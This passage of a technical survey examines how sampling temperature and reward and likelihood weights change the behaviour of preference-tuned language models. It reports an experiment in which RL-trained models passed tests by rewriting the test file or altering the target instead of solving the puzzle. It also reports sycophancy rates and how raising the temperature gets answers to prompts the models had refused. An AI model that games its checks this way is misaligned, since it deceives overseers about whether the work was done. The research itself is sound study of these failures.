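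Khalaf and colleagues extend the idea to settings that people change after training. Their definition of reward hacking assumes that turning up a setting raises both the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Lowering the temperature doesn't always raise the proxy reward, so the definition applies only over temperature ranges where a sweep shows that the reward rises as the temperature falls.

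A more recent experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), measures both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. Models solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. Each puzzle consists of two program files, one that states the problem and one that tests the answer, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A model hacks the reward when it passes the test without solving the puzzle.

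The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 percent cheated. The model almost never cheated after this. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and it learned to rewrite the test so that every answer passed. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning alone, and it learned to change the target number to one it could reach.

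| Model | Hacking rate at T = 1 | Hacking rate, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.0% | 60.7% |

Greedy decoding increased hacking by the larger model. With greedy decoding, the model passed the test on at least 96.3 percent of puzzles and solved at most 3.7 percent. At T = 1, it passed on at least 85 percent and solved at most 15 percent. These figures are consistent with the proxy reward rising while the true reward falls, but they don't prove it, because the attempts at T = 1 that weren't hacks may have been failures instead of correct solutions.

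Khalifa and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the larger model on a single way of cheating, while reinforcement learning alone left the smaller model's outputs more varied. The smaller model's nearly constant cheating rate has other possible explanations. It may always cheat on some puzzles and never on others, in which case temperature would make no difference. Or greedy decoding may increase cheating on some puzzles and reduce it on others by about the same amount. Measuring the cheating rate on each puzzle would distinguish these cases.

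In this experiment, training changed the model's behaviour far more than temperature did. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's hacking rate from near zero to 85 percent, and greedy decoding added 11 percentage points. Before reinforcement learning, almost all of the same model's responses were honest, so greedy decoding would probably have favoured honest attempts.

Some research on reward hacking varies a different temperature, which controls how strongly a program favours the highest-scoring of several finished responses. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model of this process and finds that error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, because very sharp selection amplifies the scorer's mistakes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in robot control, where the program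 increasingly favoured actions with inflated scores as the number of candidates grew. These findings don't carry over directly to decoding, because a lower decoding temperature puts more weight on likelihood as well as on the score.

### Sycophancy and refusals

In *SPINE* (2026), a test of sycophancy, temperature had almost no effect on how often DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with a user who was wrong. Sycophancy might plausibly show reward amplification because raters may prefer agreement. In the test, a simulated user repeatedly insists on a false belief, and a failure is counted only if the model itself asserts that the belief is true. By the 25th turn, the model had failed in 91 to 93 percent of conversations at all four temperatures tested, with no consistent trend.

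The failure rates were already so high that lowering the temperature could not raise them much. The simulated user also responds to what the model writes, so conversations at different temperatures soon contain different arguments. A better test of temperature alone would use the same conversation up to a point where the model gives in about half the time, then sample the next reply many times at each temperature.

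Low temperatures may make refusals more common. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models were supposed to refuse. They identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each of those prompts at higher temperatures. At T = 2, an average of 91.9 percent of the responses were still refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of these prompts received at least one coherent answer in ten attempts.

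The researchers measured only the prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding, so these results don't show that lowering the temperature raises the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 90 percent of the time at T = 1 and another 10 percent of the time, and that greedy decoding produces the more common outcome for each. The overall refusal rate is 50 percent with either method. But if you measure only the first prompt, refusals fall from 100 percent under greedy decoding to 90 percent at T = 1. This comparison leaves out the second prompt, where refusals rise from 0 to 10 percent.

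Even so, ordinary decoding could favour refusals at low temperatures because they tend to start the same way, while answers can start in many ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.4, always with the same token, and starts an answer with one of three other tokens, each with probability 0.2. It then refuses 40 percent of the time at T = 1, 57 percent at T = 0.5 and always under greedy decoding.

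In this example, the extra refusals occur because refusals are worded uniformly, and the reward could be the same for refusing and answering. Howard and colleagues also found that, on prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 43 percent of its samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those samples no longer matched a known refusal opening, and the rest were refusals in different words. To measure the effect of temperature on refusals, a sweep would need to include prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding and count refusals by meaning rather than by opening words.

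## Changing the weights on reward and likelihood separately

Lowering the temperature puts more weight on both the learned reward and the reference model's likelihoods, so a temperature sweep measures the combined effect of both changes. Anyone who has the tuned model and its reference model can change each weight separately and measure its effect.

For a tuned model π, consider the distributions

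π_ref(y)^a × (π(y)/π_ref(y))^b, rescaled,

where a is the likelihood weight and b is the reward weight. Several familiar models are special cases:

| a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Reference model |
| 1 | 1 | Tuned model |
| 1/T | 0 | Reference model at temperature T |
| 1/T | 1/T | Tuned model at temperature T |
| 1 | Above 1 | Tuned model with a smaller KL coefficient |

If the tuned model is the tilted policy, weighting likelihood by a and reward by b, both positive, is equivalent to ideal training with a KL coefficient of βa/b followed by sampling at a temperature of 1/a. For example, with β = 0.1, the weights a = 2 and b = 4 correspond to training with a coefficient of 0.05 and sampling at T = 0.5. The ratio b/a determines how much likelihood one unit of reward can offset. Lowering the temperature raises both weights equally, so the ratio stays at 1.

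To generate text with these weights, a program runs both models at each token and combines their logits before the softmax:

a × h_ref + b × (h_tuned − h_ref)

If a = b, the reference logits cancel, so ordinary low-temperature decoding doesn't need the reference model. Like token-level temperature, this method rescales the logits at every step, so it only approximates applying the weights to whole responses.

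Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the tuned model gives each 0.5. Lowering the temperature leaves them equally likely. Doubling only the reward weight b raises the first token's probability to 0.8, while doubling only the likelihood weight a lowers it to 0.2.

The rule for expected reward also splits into one term for each weight. For an ideal tuned model, raising b changes expected reward at a rate of Var(r)/β, and raising a changes it at a rate of Cov(r, log π_ref).

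### Decoding-time realignment

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) keep a at 1 and vary b to find a good KL coefficient without training a new model for each candidate value. In the ideal case, multiplying the log-ratio by b gives the model that training with a coefficient of β/b would have produced. Their method, DeRa, draws each token from the combined logits b × h_tuned + (1 − b) × h_ref. Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids this but gives worse results.

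They first tested DeRa on a task with a known reward. They trained a small summarization model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with a penalty of 1 for any other length. As b increased, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. The summaries from both also got worse, as judged by PaLM 2, a larger language model, because the reward measured only length.

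On Reddit posts, they tuned a T5-Large model with a learned reward and β = 0.1, then tried values of b from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 compared the summaries for 1,000 posts. Values of b above 1 improved the win rate, and so did retraining with the corresponding coefficients. For a version tuned with DPO, a value of b below 1 worked better. The same nominal β of 0.1 was therefore too large for training with the learned reward and too small for DPO.

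DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on another measure, the share of stored pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. They agreed closely when b was small and diverged as b increased. Similar win rates therefore don't show that two models assign similar probabilities.

Very high values of b can make the text incoherent. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned with DPO, how to make a fake credit card. With b = 0, the model gave instructions. With b = 1, it advised against the idea, and with b = 10 it still objected, but its words ran together. They sampled these answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the effective weights in the last case were about a = 1.4 and b = 14. In another task, they asked a model to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding new ones. Raising b to 2 reduced the additions, but at b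 = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

A likely reason is that a large b magnifies small differences between the two models' probabilities for tokens that are very unlikely under both. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and one in 100,000 under the tuned model, while a sensible token has a probability of 0.5 under both. At b = 2, the sensible token is still 5,000 times more likely than the nonsense token. At b = 10, the nonsense token is 20,000 times more likely. Lowering the temperature can't cause this reversal, because it never changes the ranking of tokens.

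### What DeRa found in chat and reasoning models

Reducing b can restore abilities that preference tuning weakened. Liu and colleagues varied b from 0 to 2 for Zephyr-7B and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The score was close to its peak at b = 1 and slightly lower at b = 0.5. They then retrained the model with β = 0.2, the coefficient that b = 0.5 corresponds to.

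| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

The retrained model recovered most of the lost arithmetic ability and kept most of the gain in truthfulness. A temperature sweep could not have tested this trade-off.

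Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested DeRa at b = 2 on four models tuned with DPO. The table shows the models' win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Model | Reference | DPO (b = 1) | DeRa (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

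Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 also rose for the two larger models, both with and without a correction for length. They fell for the two smaller models, but those figures are doubtful. The paper gives the same pair of scores, 4.50 and 4.97, for both small models under DeRa, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

To avoid running two models, Zhu and colleagues also trained the reference model to imitate the combined distribution, which produces a single model for each value of b. Their reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the tuned model was DeepScaleR, the same model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics.

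| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| DeepScaleR (b = 1) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Imitation of b = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Imitation of b = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| Imitation of b = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48% |
| Imitation of b = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |

As b increased, the answers kept getting shorter, but accuracy peaked and then fell. DeepScaleR differs from its reference in both accuracy and length, and b multiplies both differences. The peak is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the gain from 37.5 to 41.3 percent amounts to about one more correct answer.

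The reward weight b can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues added a small trainable layer to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained the layer on short solutions, so the log-ratio mostly measured brevity. Setting b below zero pushed the model away from short answers and raised its average accuracy on the three benchmarks by nearly 4 percent.

Liu and colleagues show how DeRa can combine models tuned on different rewards, each with its own weight, and the same algebra works for successive stages of tuning. In the earlier example with four training stages, the final log odds were +2. Doubling only the RLVR contribution raises them to +5, and doubling only the pretrained model's contribution lowers them to −6.

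### Tempering the reference and tilting by reward

DeRa gets its reward from the log-ratio, so it also multiplies training errors. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues use a separate reward model instead and set both weights freely:

π_ref(y)^a × exp(w × r(y)), rescaled,

where w is the weight on the raw score, equal to b/β for an ideal tuned model. They tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. The reference model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which can read images, and its answer was a single letter, so they could calculate the distribution exactly. They paired it with an artificial proxy reward that favoured the correct answer at a rate they controlled. They chose the weights using 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041.

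Without the proxy, the model was right 63.4 percent of the time when sampled at T = 1 and 66.1 percent under greedy decoding. Sharpening the likelihood therefore raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without any reward. When the model followed only the proxy, its accuracy equaled the proxy's, whether that was high or low.

The best weights depended on how reliable the proxy was. When it was very accurate, the best likelihood weight was close to zero because the model added little information. At moderate accuracy, the best likelihood weight was larger. When the proxy was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best reward weight was negative because the proxy's choice was evidence against an answer. Two other image-reading models gave similar results. Adjusting the temperature can't reproduce these changes in the weights.

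For long responses, exact calculation is impossible, so the method draws n candidates from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp((a − 1) log π_ref + w r). The weight on log π_ref is a − 1 because drawing from the reference model already weights candidates by their likelihood once. In a test on arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with the likelihoods of four language models, averaged over tokens. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, the best weight was about zero on its own likelihood and 33.9 on that of Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma-3-1B was right 43.7 percent of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 81.5 percent. A model's own likelihood may add very little when a better model is available to score the candidates.

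### HedgeTune: choosing only the reward weight

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, is the case with a fixed at 1. It chooses how strongly to select for a proxy reward, using a small set of responses that also have gold scores. In its version closest to the formulas here, a program draws several candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λu). Here u is the candidate's percentile by proxy score and λ is the reward weight. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which

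Cov(g, u) = 0

among the selected responses, where g is the gold reward. Below that point, responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so a larger weight helps. Above it, they are worse.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that equalled the gold reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the proxy rose as the gold reward fell. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 percent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more gold reward than always picking the highest-scoring candidate, once there were about 50 to choose from. They also trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the gold reward, the best λ was zero, which leaves the reference model unchanged.

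They claim to prove that expected gold reward has at most one peak or trough as the weight λ changes, for any bounded gold reward. This is too broad. For example, if the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 70th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others, then expected gold reward rises from 0.20 to about 0.39 as λ increases, falls to about 0.06, and then climbs towards 1. The claim does hold for exponential weights if gold reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. Checking several values of λ is therefore safer than relying on a single solution of the equation.

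Wang and colleagues compared letting both weights vary freely with a restricted version, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune. The restricted version fixes the likelihood weight a at 1 and keeps the reward weight at or above zero. When the proxy was no better than guessing, this version set the reward weight to zero and matched the reference model's 63.4 percent. It could not reach the 66.1 percent of greedy decoding because that requires changing a.

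### A four-cell test

Changing the two weights separately is a simple way to test why a given temperature changes reward. This test is derived here from the two-weight formula and doesn't come from a published study. To explain the effect of T = 0.5, we can sample the model at four settings: both weights at 1, each weight doubled alone, and both doubled. The logits for each setting are as follows.

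| a | b | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | h_tuned |
| 1 | 2 | 2 h_tuned − h_ref |
| 2 | 1 | h_tuned + h_ref |
| 2 | 2 | 2 h_tuned |

For the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the exact results are:

| a | b | Expected reward | Average log π_ref | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.66 | −1.70 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2.63 | −2.61 | C |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.87 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1.78 | −1.79 | B |

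Halving the temperature doubles both weights and raises expected reward from 1.66 to 1.78. A temperature sweep would show only this net change, not the larger, opposing effects of the two weights. Doubling the reward weight b alone adds 0.97, and doubling the likelihood weight a alone subtracts 0.97. The two changes together add 0.12 because doubling a subtracts only 0.85 once b is already 2. Averaged over the two possible orders, the reward weight contributes +1.03 and the likelihood weight −0.91.

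A small net effect can therefore hide strong reward amplification. If the proxy reward has errors, the large effect of b shows how strong the pressure to exploit them is, and the effect of a shows how much likelihood counteracts that pressure. Scoring the answers with a gold reward as well shows whether either change improves them. If doubling b lowers even the proxy reward, the log-ratio is a poor predictor of that reward, probably because of training error.

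The test could also help explain the conflicting sweeps in the previous section. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, proxy reward fell as the temperature dropped. If their Llama 2 model is close to its tilted policy, doubling a should lower reward by more than doubling b raises it. For the PPO summarizer that people preferred under greedy decoding, the four cells would show how much of the benefit comes from a.

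The test needs no more responses per setting than an ordinary sweep. With two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, as in the earlier calculation, the error is about 0.02 for each weight's average effect and 0.045 for the interaction. The test could therefore detect an interaction of 0.12, but not measure it precisely.

Doubling b can already take a poorly fitted model into incoherent text. A factor of 1.25, which corresponds to T = 0.8, is a safer start, and someone should read a sample of outputs from each setting. With token-level decoding, the results also include the effect of rescaling at each step. To estimate the sequence-level effect, one can draw many responses from the tuned model at T = 1 and choose among them with probability proportional to

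exp((a − 1) log π_ref + (b − 1) log(π/π_ref)).

This works for small changes in the weights. For large changes or long responses, one or two candidates receive almost all the probability, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

### Lowering the temperature, changing b, or retraining

Lowering the temperature takes the least work, and it makes sense when a sweep shows that it raises the gold reward, whether the gain comes from the weight on reward, the weight on likelihood or both. If the four-cell test shows that raising b helps and raising a hurts, raising b alone will do better than lowering the temperature. DeRa can find a suitable value of b, and retraining or imitation can then build it into a single model. If raising b hurts the gold reward and raising a helps, a smaller b is the better choice, possibly with a lower temperature as well.

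A developer who knows how people will decode a model can train it for that decoding procedure. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider any fixed procedure that turns a model's distribution into the distribution of its final outputs. They aim to maximize how often those outputs beat the reference model's outputs after the same procedure, with a KL penalty on the model itself. They prove that ordinary RLHF with a suitably altered reward gives the best model for this objective. The right alteration depends on the decoding procedure, and finding it exactly is impractical for real models.

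Their practical version replaces each score with its percentile among 100 responses from the reference model, then applies a formula suited to the decoder. If the program will choose the best of four responses, an exponential function emphasizes differences near the top of the range, since the other three responses won't be used. To defend against an attacker who tries four times and keeps the most harmful response, the function emphasizes differences near the bottom. With a larger reward model as the judge, this raised win rates compared with the best existing methods by up to 3 percent for helpfulness and 8 percent for summaries with best-of-four selection, and by up to 5 percent for harmlessness against the worst of four. They didn't test the effect of changing the sampling temperature.

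For a sequence-level temperature, an exact correction is easy to derive. Suppose the developer wants the final outputs to follow the tilted policy even though users will sample at T. The model must then be the tilted policy raised to the power T, so that sampling at T cancels the exponent. Ordinary KL-regularized training produces this model if the reward is

T × r + β(T − 1) log π_ref.

In the three-response example with T = 0.5, training with this reward gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.37 and 0.35. Sampling at T = 0.5 then restores the original probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.36. The correction is equivalent to training with Slocum and colleagues' separate coefficients, with β/T on the entropy and β on the cross-entropy.

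If the developer instead wants a low temperature to increase the weight on reward but not on likelihood, the training reward should be r + β(T − 1) log π_ref. Sampling at T then gives the same result as an ideal model trained on r with a KL coefficient of βT. In the example at T = 0.5, expected reward would be 2.63 instead of 1.78.

Both rewards include a bonus for text that the reference model finds unlikely, because T − 1 is negative. With β = 0.1 and T = 0.5, a response that is 24 log units less likely than another gets 1.2 more units of reward. Long responses have low total likelihoods, so the model may learn to ramble during training. In the ideal case, sampling at exactly the intended T removes this bias, but a user who chooses T = 1 would get rambling responses.

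## Whether a higher temperature undoes preference tuning

Raising the sampling temperature usually can't turn a preference-tuned model back into its reference model, even though lowering it amplifies the learned reward. A higher temperature reduces the weight on likelihood under the reference model as much as the weight on reward, so the outputs become more random rather than more like the reference model's.

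### The one case where it works

Sampling at a sequence-level temperature k gives back the reference model only if the tuned model is the reference model raised to the power k and rescaled. The log-probability of an ideal tuned model is log π_ref + r/β minus a constant, so this requires

r(y) = β(k − 1) log π_ref(y) + constant.

A higher temperature can undo preference tuning only if the reward is a linear function of the reference log-likelihood. The constant can differ between prompts, but the slope must be the same for one temperature to work on all of them. With β = 0.1 and a slope of 0.15, for example, k is 2.5. With such a reward, preference tuning is likelihood-based selection, because the reward favours outputs that were already probable under the reference model.

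If the slope is between −β and 0, tuning has flattened the reference model's distribution, and a temperature below 1 restores it. At −β the tuned model gives every response the same probability, and below −β it reverses the reference model's ranking. In the last two cases, no positive temperature recovers the reference model.

The table uses the earlier example with three responses and β = 1. In one version the reward equals log π_ref, so k = 2. In the other, the responses have their original scores of 0, 1.5 and 3.

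| Model | Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward equal to log π_ref | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | under 0.01 |
| Reward equal to log π_ref | 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Original scores | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Original scores | 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Original scores | → ∞ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the original scores, tuning moved A from first place to last. Temperature never changes the ranking, so A's probability can't rise above one third, although the reference model gives it 70 percent. Expected reward falls only slightly, from 1.66 at T = 1 to 1.50 at an infinite temperature. The reference model's expected reward is 0.53, so even sampling uniformly at random removes only about a seventh of what tuning added. Setting the reward weight b to 0 restores the reference model exactly in both versions, but this requires access to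 that model.

Even when the linear condition holds, ordinary decoding does not recover the reference model's distribution, because it applies the temperature at each token. In the earlier example, the reference model starts with *a* 40 percent of the time. If tuning squares the probabilities of the complete responses, the tuned model starts with *a* 57 percent of the time. A sequence-level temperature of 2 brings this back to 40 percent, but a token-level temperature of 2 lowers it only to 54 percent.

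Anyone with both models can test the condition by plotting log π against log π_ref for many responses to one prompt. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope is k. Scatter around the line comes from the part of tuning that temperature can't remove. As with the earlier check of the log-ratio against the score, it's best to compare responses of similar length.

### Why reward might follow likelihood

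The linear condition sounds artificial, but part of a real reward may satisfy it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + c × log π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is how well the response does its job, c is the strength of the bias (they write it as α), and the noise depends only on the prompt.

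To estimate c, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more likely response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated c at 0.57 ± 0.07 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using likelihoods from GLM 4.5 Base.

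With this reward, the ideal tuned model is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

At β = 0.1 and c = 0.57, the exponent on the reference model is 6.7. The effect is greatest when many responses are equally good, as with jokes about coffee. A joke that is twice as likely as another under the reference model becomes about 100 times as likely after tuning, even though people find the two equally funny. Zhang and colleagues point out that, among equally good responses, the tuned model is the reference model at a low temperature.

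The size of that exponent is doubtful, though. The estimate came from log-likelihoods per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole response. If 0.57 applies to the average per token, then for 200-token responses each unit of total log-likelihood adds about 0.003 to the reward. The exponent is then 1.03 instead of 6.7, so the distribution is barely sharpened. The reward would also no longer be linear in the total when responses differ in length, so no single temperature would undo the bias exactly.

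It's also not certain that all of c is bias. Even with correctness held fixed, one answer can be clearer and better organized than another, and that answer may well be both more likely and more helpful.

Suppose the model of the bias is right anyway. Raising the temperature to 1 + c/β then gives

π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/(β + c)), rescaled.

This is the model that ideal training on the true reward alone would have produced with a KL coefficient of β + c (0.67 in the example), not the reference model. A higher temperature could therefore completely remove the raters' preference for familiar text and still leave a weaker preference for good answers. For some uses, that may be better than recovering the reference model.

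*Verbalized Sampling* proposes changing the prompt instead, so that the user asks for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. So much of the lost variety is still available in the tuned model, even if raising the temperature is a poor way to reach it.

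Later papers have questioned the remedy more than the bias. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the prompt did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt closed at most 12 percent of the gap between the distribution a 1.5-billion-parameter model was supposed to sample from and the one it produced. That model is small, though, and Zhang and colleagues had already reported that larger models benefit more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding about raters but disputes that models always end up too uniform. Depending on the model and dataset, some vary more than the data they should match, and raising their temperature would make the mismatch worse.

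### Calibration on questions with short answers

The best evidence that temperature can reverse an effect of tuning comes from calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80 percent probability are right 80 percent of the time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. A model that Anthropic had further trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

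This is what we would expect if RLHF had raised the odds between options to the power 2.5. Odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) would become 32 to 1 (97 percent), and T = 2.5 would restore the original odds. Kadavath and colleagues also mention an earlier result on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

But calibration is a much weaker requirement than recovering the reference model. If a question has only two options and tuning doesn't change which one is more likely, some temperature will always restore the original probabilities, whatever the reward was. The more informative finding is that a single temperature restored calibration across many questions. Even then, the model's probabilities can differ greatly from the reference model's, because calibration is an average. Suppose the reference model gives its favoured option 90 percent on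 half the questions and 60 percent on the rest, and is right at those rates. A model that picks the same options but always gives them 75 percent is also perfectly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues describe the test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that the shift after RLHF varies. They trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token, and it improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a single k.

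Slocum and colleagues tested the calibration of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. After DPO, the model was clearly worse calibrated than the fine-tuned model it started from. They then trained new versions at higher global temperatures, with a larger entropy coefficient relative to the cross-entropy coefficient. Calibration improved quickly as the global temperature rose, while accuracy stayed about the same. At temperatures slightly above 1, calibration and accuracy were both better than with DPO.

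Calibration also soon became better than the starting model's. So a well-calibrated model hasn't necessarily returned to its reference, and the temperature that gives the best calibration may be higher or lower than the one that comes closest to undoing the tuning.

Even at the maximum temperature, models also preferred phrases that express certainty to phrases that express doubt, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 0.8 to answers with confident phrases, −1.9 to answers with doubtful phrases and 4.0 to plain answers. A higher temperature narrows a preference like this but can't reverse it. If the reference model favoured doubtful phrases, only removing the reward would restore that preference.

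### What happens to longer text

Longer text lacks two advantages of multiple-choice answers, which are one token long and have few sensible options. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At T = 1.4 the stories varied more, but one of their examples breaks down halfway into invented words and scraps of computer code. A model trained at a global temperature of 2 produced about as much variety with far fewer errors, though it still wrote some odd sentences.

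They also ran a larger comparison with 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity by how far apart the responses were in meaning, how much they disagreed and how varied their content was. They measured quality by the win rate on Arena-Hard, the score from a separate reward model, or the likelihood under the reference model. Training at a higher global temperature gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's token-level temperature on all nine pairings of these measures. It gave a better trade-off on six of the nine when DPO used nucleus, top-k or min-p sampling, which all cut off unlikely tokens. Quality eventually fell with either approach, but the models trained at a higher global temperature never produced mostly nonsense, even at a temperature of 11. The researchers stopped raising DPO's temperature at 1.5 because nearly every response beyond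 that was incoherent.

A calculation shows how a modest temperature can do so much damage. Suppose that at T = 1, one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 at every step, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. A 50-token story has a 95 percent chance of containing no nonsense. At T = 1.4, the nonsense tokens' combined probability rises to 9 percent per step, and the chance of a story with no nonsense drops below 1 percent.

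This is also evidence against the linear condition. If tuning had raised all the reference model's token probabilities to the power 1.4, it would have made nonsense much rarer, and T = 1.4 would only have restored the reference model's low rate of nonsense. The garbled stories suggest that tuning sharpened the choice between sensible continuations much more than it suppressed nonsense. This is plausible because preference data mostly compare one readable response with another.

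The same calculation makes it unclear why the models trained at a global temperature stayed readable. A global temperature preserves the ranking of whole responses, as Slocum and colleagues point out, but a vast number of unlikely responses can still take most of the probability between them. In the example, each step is the same regardless of what came before, so token-level and sequence-level temperature are equivalent, and at T = 2 either one makes about three quarters of the tokens nonsense. A more likely explanation is that the models' training loss only compares stored pairs of responses, so nothing in it pushes probability towards gibberish. If so, these models are not exact sequence-level versions of the DPO model at T = 2. That makes them better in practice, but they are not evidence that a true sequence-level temperature would work.

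Small increases in temperature can still be useful when someone can check many attempts. Slocum and colleagues also tuned a model on a broader preference dataset and tested it on math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The table shows the percentage of problems the model answered correctly at least once.

| Model | GSM8K easy, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts |
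|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 1 | 34.2 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 30.6 |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 15.6 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Trained at global temperature 1.1 | 24.3 | 58.3 | 29.2 |
| Trained at global temperature 1.2 | 21.9 | 43.1 | 31.9 |

Plain DPO does best when the model gets a single attempt. With 128 attempts at hard problems, variety helps, and DPO at T = 1.1 gets much of the benefit without any retraining. On MATH it does slightly better than the model trained at 1.1, but with only 200 problems from each dataset, the gap could be chance. At 1.2 the token-level version performs very poorly. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO does better on the hard GSM8K problems and the retrained models do better on hard MATH.

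### Matching the spread without matching the distribution

Someone without the reference model can raise the temperature until the outputs are as varied as human text, but this may not undo the tuning. In the three-response example, the tuned model at T = 0.15 has almost the same entropy as the reference model (0.74 compared with 0.75), but it gives response A a probability of 3 percent instead of 70 percent. Matching the entropy here requires lowering the temperature, because tuning had spread the probability more evenly.

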